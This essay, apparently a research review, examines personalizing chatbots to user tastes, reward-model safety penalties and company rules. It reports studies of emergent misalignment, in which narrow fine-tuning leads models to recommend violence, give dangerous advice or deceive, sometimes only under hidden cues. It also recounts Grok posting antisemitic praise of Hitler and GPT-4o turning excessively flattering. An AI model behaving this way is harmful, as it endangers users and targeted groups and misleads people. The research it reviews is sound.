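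*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues against using preferences as the target of alignment, because they don't capture the values and reasons behind a choice. An AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on. On this view, a chatbot can write Frank's jokes as part of an assistant's job, but it has no duty to mock an ethnic group for a user, because the group's members would also have to accept the standard.

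But people also disagree about roles. Some want an assistant to write anything legal, and others want one with a conscience. Finding standards that everyone affected could accept requires learning what those people, including the ones with disfavored views, would object to. A simulated user that softens those views would make agreement look easier than it is. The argument from roles also supports accurate records, since a preference dataset is meant to show what people prefer.

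### Whether a learned taste stays contained

All of this assumes that a model can learn one offensive taste without changing in other ways. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones, gives reason to doubt that. In the first demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then recommended violence as a way to make money. According to Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), emergent misalignment differs from simply ceasing to refuse harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but without the same broad misbehavior.

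Training a model on bad taste can have a similar effect. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which a user asked an open question about music, architecture or atmosphere and the model replied with an unpopular preference. None of the answers was harmful. When asked the questions from the original research, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed with the same force in the same contexts, had a notably smaller effect. Milder wording and longer explanations did not prevent the misbehavior, which also appeared in Qwen2.5 32B.

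Woodruff found these tastes by asking already misaligned models what they liked, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more. The result may therefore depend on which unpopular tastes went into the data. It also doesn't show whether the model became malicious or merely contrary. One commenter suggested using unpopular but benign opinions to tell these apart. Another proposed having the user ask directly for an unpopular taste, which would be closer to personalization, where the model gives Frank what he asked for.

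In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained GPT-4.1 Nano on 200 correct and harmless answers with a theme close to toilet humor, such as "Dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers, including advice to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. However, the toilet answers were initially much less predictable for the model, with about twice the surprisal of the ordinary ones, so learning them changed it more. The size of the change probably isn't the whole explanation, because a commenter's version in mystical language had even higher surprisal and produced less misbehavior.

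Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | Examples | Coherent answers, out of 1,200 | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | 5,000 | 918 | 5.9% |
| Toilet themes | 200 | 1,039 | 4.5% |

These rates depended strongly on the judge. With another way of reading the scores, the rate for aesthetic tastes was 3.7% when GPT-4o Mini judged and 8.0% when GPT-5 Mini judged the same answers. Gupta and colleagues describe no control trained on ordinary tastes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, noted in a comment on Bostock's post that even benign training can produce rates of 1 to 2% on these tests. The replication makes it likely that the effect is real, but it doesn't show whether the cause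 is a new character, weakened safety training, or damage to the model's abilities. Nearly a quarter of the answers after the aesthetic training were incoherent.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025) describes the experiment closest to Frank's case. A researcher who posts as megasilverfist had a model add frequent obscenities to encyclopedia-style answers and change nothing else. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile or inaccurate, leaving about 2,000. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B became rude and less coherent. The automatic judge often mistook rudeness for harm, even after the researcher told it that swearing was acceptable. For example, it gave a score of zero to a reply in which the trained model insulted a bored user and offered to help him.

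The researcher read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst and considered only a few, apparently 10, clearly malicious. None from a model trained on the clean originals were. The malicious answers sounded more like an unpleasant person than a cartoon villain. One was a demand for help finding a woman who had left, and it described her in degrading sexual terms. These are one person's judgments of one small model, and relatives checked ten of them. In a later note, megasilverfist reports that different training sets cause internal changes that form distinct clusters. This would fit the difference in character, but the full results weren't yet available.

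How far training spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets, including insecure code and wrong financial advice, and tested each for eight kinds of misbehavior. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

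If a model misbehaved 10% of the time before training and 55% after, the change is 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed. The two newest models changed least, though Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Gemma 4 also changed by 0.425 in deception, despite its low average. The team ran each combination only once, and the results show how much models vary but don't establish how a current model would respond to Frank's jokes.

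None of these experiments involved a personalized model. Each model expressed the taste as its own and to everyone, whereas a personalized model would tell dirty jokes to Frank because he likes them. That difference may matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original research, included a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, and the model trained on these exchanges showed no misalignment in the main tests. Frank's request might likewise be an ordinary reason for a crude answer.

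The misbehavior could also appear only when a prompt contains certain cues. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed the standard tests after attempts to fix them but still misbehaved when given such cues. Frank's profile could be one. A developer could test for this by training one chatbot on Frank's choices and another on those of a man who loves puns, then asking both about money, medicine and marriage, with and without the profiles. Until someone does that, it is safer to keep a crude taste in a separate reward model or a profile that the chatbot reads than to train the chatbot itself to express it. That avoids the kind of training used in these experiments, although a profile could still affect unrelated answers.

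### Four requests

Frank's private jokes are the easiest case for learning. He wants to laugh, so Harsanyi's exclusion of malice doesn't apply, and his preference concerns his own enjoyment. Recording it makes predictions about him more accurate, and satisfying it hurts nobody. He should be able to see and delete the record, since he might not want his daughter to find it. The remaining objection is spillover, which is a reason to choose the training method carefully and check that the chatbot still gives him sensible medical advice. The model also has to learn when the taste applies, because he wants a clean joke for his granddaughter's card.

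A public post mocking an ethnic group hurts people who never chose to read it, so the chatbot should decline to write it. Dworkin defended people's legal right to publish hateful opinions, but that right doesn't oblige a company to write them. Keeping a record of the taste under the user's name has little value for personalization, since the chatbot can recognize the request when it comes, and the record could ruin the user if it leaked. But an anonymous dataset should include the taste. If 5% of users would choose such a post, a developer needs that figure to know how many people a limit affects and how often the chatbot will face the request. A simulated user should therefore choose the mockery when the person it simulates would.

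If the same man wants the joke only for himself, the case against satisfying him is weaker. The group's members may never hear it, as in Smart's example. But he could easily post it, and the chatbot can't check his promise not to. People who think contempt is wrong in itself will still refuse him, while those who agree with Smart will weigh a small risk of harm to others against a small pleasure. The evidence on preferences can't settle that disagreement.

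The compulsive gambler wants encouragement on Saturday night but wishes on Monday that someone had stopped him. The record of his preferences is most useful as a reason for the chatbot to decline to encourage him. His wish on Monday is probably closer to what Harsanyi meant by a true preference, since he is calm and knows what he lost. A dataset that pooled his choices from both days would show a mild preference for encouragement, which he has on neither day. The developer should record when he made each choice and have the chatbot follow his Monday instructions on Saturday.

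Without such instructions, the chatbot has to guess who gambles compulsively. Suppose 5% of people who ask for encouragement do, and the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Only about 30% of the people it flags would be compulsive gamblers. Refusing to discuss betting with everyone flagged would insult many adults who gamble harmlessly. Leaving out the promise of a win makes little difference to those adults, so it is a reasonable response even to a weak signal. The company should also keep the flag away from anyone who sells bets.

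One-sided political news is harder because it harms many people a little. Suppose Ray prefers reports that support his view on immigration. Many of his political preferences concern what other people should get, so Dworkin's rule would exclude much of what he wants and most of what his opponents want. The rule makes sense as a limit on how a government justifies a policy, but applying it to what people may read would be absurd. Gârbacea raises a more practical objection. A system that keeps confirming Ray's beliefs may prevent him from ever revising them, and if everyone has such a system, people lose the common facts they need to argue with each other. Giving everyone the same neutral text also has a drawback. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on a disputed question.

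Part of the danger comes from how the chatbot uses an accurate prediction. If Ray picks the report that supports his view 70% of the time, a chatbot that always sends the report he is more likely to pick will send him that kind every time. It could instead send such reports about 70% of the time, which would follow his taste without making it more extreme. Ray is an adult, and it is lawful for him to ask for only one side. If he does, the chatbot can agree as long as the reports are true and it tells him what it is leaving out.

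## How proposals and companies limit personalization

A developer who wants a model to learn a user's preferences without always satisfying them has to decide where the limits are and who may change them. Researchers and companies have set these limits differently, as three requests show. Frank wants his chatbot to swear when it talks to him. Ray wants an essay that argues only for lower immigration. Carl wants a post that abuses an ethnic group.

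### Limits set by law, company and user

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues divide decisions about a model's output into three tiers. Tier One restrictions, which nobody can change, cover output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The company that provides the model has to enforce them. Tier Two contains rules that the provider, or a company building an application on the model, chooses to add. These can forbid swearing, for example, or require the model to present several views on whether cannabis should be legal. In Tier Three, users choose what they like within the limits of the first two tiers. A chatbot would mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, but it could answer those that break a Tier Two rule with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

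The chatbot can swear for Frank unless a company objects. Kirk and colleagues think a rude or sarcastic chatbot may be acceptable, but they warn that employees with full control over a company's chatbot might use it to write abusive messages, so an employer could forbid swearing at work. The chatbot can also write Ray's essay, because political views can vary within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. A company could still require the chatbot to include the other side.

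The framework is less clear about Carl. Kirk and colleagues place hate speech in Tier One, along with other content that already breaks the law. But abuse of an ethnic group can be a crime in Germany and is usually legal in the United States, so an American company would forbid Carl's post only if it chose to do so under Tier Two. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full set of principles for deciding what belongs in which tier. They also assume that companies act in good faith or that regulators make them comply, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt an open model and ignore all three tiers.

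In the journal version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) still recommend a hierarchy of limits based on risk. They add that the greatest risks depend on how a system learns. Profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when it infers a user's traits from behavior, while explicit ratings do more to reinforce the user's own selection biases. They don't claim that people would, on reflection, approve of everything a personalized model gives them. Such a model could therefore encourage a compulsive gambler to bet unless a company forbids it.

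### Limits set by effect

Gârbacea sorts behavior mainly by whom it affects. Style and tone can be personalized because they mostly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people must stay the same for everyone. Cases in between, such as value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users, need safeguards.

| Request | Kirk and colleagues | Gârbacea |
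|---|---|---|
| Frank's swearing | Frank decides, unless a company forbids it | Suitable for personalization |
| Ray's essay | Ray decides, but a company may require other views | Allowed with safeguards |
| Carl's post | Forbidden where it is illegal; elsewhere, companies decide | Forbidden for everyone |

The safeguards would let Ray see, correct and delete what the system has learned about his politics. Gârbacea also suggests training the system to satisfy users as far as possible while still showing them a minimum variety of viewpoints. Many people don't want to see only opinions like their own, and the system could learn that preference too. Ray hardly needs this protection for an essay he commissioned, since he knows it is one-sided. It makes more sense for a news summary that gradually drifts toward his views without his asking.

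The two proposals differ on falsehoods. Suppose Ray wants his essay to include a made-up crime statistic. Inventing one is usually legal, so Kirk and colleagues would let companies decide whether to allow it. Gârbacea would require every system to refuse.

They also differ on how much a company's own taste should count. Under the three tiers, a company may ban swearing simply because it dislikes swearing. Gârbacea does not rule out such a ban, but her categories give no grounds for one in a private conversation with Frank, and she objects to imposing dominant norms on people who don't share them.

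It is less clear whether a chatbot may encourage the climber who wants to go up without a rope. Gârbacea's table of categories forbids content that harms third parties, but her explanation of it also covers content that could harm the user. The chatbot may therefore encourage him under the table's wording, but not under her explanation. Kirk and colleagues would let him decide unless a company objected.

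Neither proposal covers simulated users. A developer who simulates Carl needs the model to choose the abusive post, and perhaps to write his request for it. If nobody outside the laboratory sees the output, it has no effect on the group, so Gârbacea's reason for forbidding it is weaker. Kirk and colleagues' Tier One has no exceptions, so if the post were illegal, the rule would block the simulation as well as the chatbot. A framework for preference data would need to treat simulations and chatbots separately.

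### A safety model shared by all users

One way to build such limits is to combine a personalized reward model with a safety model that is the same for everyone. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, suggest this as an addition to their own method, Meta Reward Modeling. Their method scores an answer a for user u as a weighted sum of a few shared functions. With two functions, the number they used, the score is

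R_u(a) = w_u1 × φ_1(a) + w_u2 × φ_2(a)

Only the weights w differ between users. The method learns starting weights that can be quickly adjusted to a new user from a few choices, and its training emphasizes users whose choices the model predicts badly. On PRISM, it predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a model that gave everyone the same scores. In one version, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users was about 38%, worse than guessing. Some of these users probably ranked that low by chance, since each had few test choices, but others may have unusual tastes.

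Nothing in the method stops a user's weights from rewarding abuse. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they propose the shared safety model as future work, so they have no results for it. In its simplest form, the safety model would subtract a penalty:

total score = R_u(a) − λ × H(a)

H(a) is the safety model's estimate of how harmful the answer is, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose Carl scores the abusive post 3 and a satire of politicians 1, while the safety model rates their harm at 0.9 and 0.1. If λ is 5, the post's final score is −1.5 and the satire's is 0.5, so the chatbot writes the satire. The penalty doesn't change R_u, which still predicts Carl's choice.

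A strong enough preference can outweigh any fixed penalty because scores have no upper limit. If Carl had scored the post 8, its total would be 3.5 and the chatbot would write it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user who always picks abuse gets a larger score gap than one who usually does, so the penalty would restrain the most determined users least. A veto avoids this by removing every answer whose H is above a threshold, such as 0.5, however much the user likes it.

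Both designs fail if the safety model has the same biases as the simulated users. Suppose the language model that played the users also labeled the safety model's training data, and it treats crudeness as harm. The safety model might then rate Frank's filthy joke at 0.8 and a clean one at 0. Even if the developer replaced the simulated choices with Frank's real ones, so that R_u correctly puts the filthy joke 2 points ahead, the penalty of 4 would leave it 2 points behind, and a veto would remove it. Frank would get the clean joke under either design. A test with simulated users wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulated Frank would also choose the clean joke.

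The same bias can let polite contempt through. If Carl's post were courteous and the safety model rated it at 0.1, its total would be 2.5 and a veto would not block it. A developer can test for both errors with texts that separate crudeness from contempt, such as a filthy joke about marriage and a polite paragraph arguing that an ethnic group is inferior. People, including members of that group, should judge these texts.

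### Limits that differ between users

A safety limit can also depend on the user. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained models to recommend films and games that would not upset the particular user. In their example, a user with a severe phobia of guns wants a film for an eight-year-old girl in which a woman fights monsters. *Resident Evil* matches that plot, but *Coraline* is a better choice for these viewers.

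The researchers defined 20 sensitivities for films and 10 for games, and had a language model infer one from each conversation. They then calculated each film's risk for a person with that sensitivity:

risk = (sum of w_i × s_i) / (3 × sum of w_i)

s_i is the film's severity, from 0 to 3, on each of five scales from IMDb's guide for parents: sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes. The weight w_i is how much each scale matters for the sensitivity. If an aversion to gore had a weight of 0.8 on violence and 0.2 on frightening scenes, a film rated 3 and 1 on those scales would have a risk of 0.87. Hao and colleagues counted a risk of 0.66 or higher as unsafe. They also used specific warnings from a website where viewers report upsetting content. If an animal dies in a film, the risk is 1 for someone who can't bear that, regardless of the other ratings.

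They first trained small open models on examples that named the unsafe titles, removed them and recommended the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for matching titles that real people had recommended, avoiding unsafe titles and listing the right number. An unsafe title cost more near the top of the list, where the user is more likely to choose it. These are some of the results for films:

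| Model | Unsafe titles in the top five | Share of people's recommendations found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after both stages | 1.2% | 11.1% |

Training made Llama both safer and better at recommending, though GPT-5.2 still found more of the titles that people had suggested. For games, Llama's safety improved much less than its recommendations did. The share of unsafe titles in its top five fell from 4.7% to 1.9%, compared with 4.0% for GPT-5.2 and 7.7% for the smallest model the researchers trained. The share of people's recommendations that appeared in its top ten rose from 5.9% to 29.1%.

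Human raters found violations in fewer than 0.5% of recommendations from two of the trained models. But in a separate check of 50 test cases, only 74% of the human recommendations that remained after filtering stayed within the user's limit. The automatic ratings evidently miss some titles that people would reject.

Personal limits suit tastes such as swearing, because a chatbot could avoid profanity with a user who hates it without taking anything away from Frank. They can't stop Carl's post, because Carl isn't sensitive to it and the people it hurts aren't the ones using the chatbot. A developer would need a shared veto for harm to others and a personal veto for harm to the user. The personal veto could also include the gambler's instruction not to encourage him. Inferring personal limits is risky because a wrong guess denies people something they wanted. In the check of 50 cases, raters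 agreed with the inferred sensitivity 93.3% of the time.

### OpenAI's rules

Company rules combine several of these ideas. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and published a major revision of the Spec on October 29, 2026. The Spec's chain of authority resembles the three tiers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains.

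The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason is that style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and context. If swearing counts as style, Frank may not have to ask for it, because the model could infer this preference from how he talks.

OpenAI is stricter about politics. Its model may give a partisan perspective when a user explicitly asks for one, but it may not infer that the user wants one. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an example in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics think. Ray would therefore get his essay when he asked for it, but the chatbot could not slant his news in proportion to his past choices unless he asked for that too.

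Carl should get a refusal, because OpenAI's 2025 rules told the model to avoid hateful content about protected groups. According to thezvi, the new version was similar in practice to the old one, with the same red lines. Carl could still discuss his opinions, since OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

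According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI also loosened its rules on sexual and other adult material in the 2025 version of the Model Spec. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* that OpenAI planned at the time to allow some of this material in appropriate contexts.

The October revision also covers people who want protection from their own impulses. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate cake. The model asks whether he wants to make an exception and places the order if he confirms. It doesn't ask if he orders cupcakes for his child's class. Under this rule, the gambler's Monday instruction would only make the model ask him to confirm on Saturday night. Thezvi argues that people should be able to set stricter limits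 on themselves. That seems right for a compulsive gambler, who can easily type "yes" while the urge lasts.

Another rule limits how the model may use what it has learned. In Clubic's example of a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, the model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. It should likewise keep Frank's taste in jokes out of an email to his daughter.

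These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an earlier failure, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering despite a rule against it. A developer who wants to know how a model treats Frank, Ray and Carl therefore has to test the model.

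### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and asks Claude to weigh most other harms case by case.

Under that version, Frank can ask for crude language if the business deploying Claude allows it. Claude gives balanced information on disputed political questions by default, but it can argue one side if Ray asks. The absolute prohibitions do not include abuse of an ethnic group, so Claude would refuse Carl based on its own judgment of the harm. Anthropic does not consider it lying when Claude plays a role that a user has set up, so honesty is no reason to refuse a developer who asks Claude to play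 Carl, though Claude may still decline because of what Carl says.

xAI has given its chatbot, Grok, more freedom to offend, with mixed results. In July 2025 its published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. That month Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. xAI removed the line, but it blamed other instructions, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear giving offense. According to the company, these led Grok to reinforce users' leanings, including hate speech in the same thread. Matching Frank's tone would only have made Grok swear. With users like Carl, the same instruction needed a limit that no user's tone could override.

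xAI also allowed more sexual material than its main rivals. In January 2026 it restricted the editing of pictures of real people, after users had made sexualized images of women without their consent. Gârbacea's distinction fits this case well, since the harm fell on people who had never used Grok.

### Federal purchasing rules

The US government limits political slant in the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

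The order has no rule on swearing and does not mention abuse like Carl's, so agencies and companies would have to set their own rules for both. A federal employee could still ask for Ray's essay, because the slant would come from the request. Personalization based on inferred politics is harder to classify. If a model learned from an employee's habits to favor one party, the developer could reply that it had built in no partisan judgment, but the employee would not have asked for the slant and might not notice it. OpenAI's rule against inferring a partisan preference would avoid this problem.
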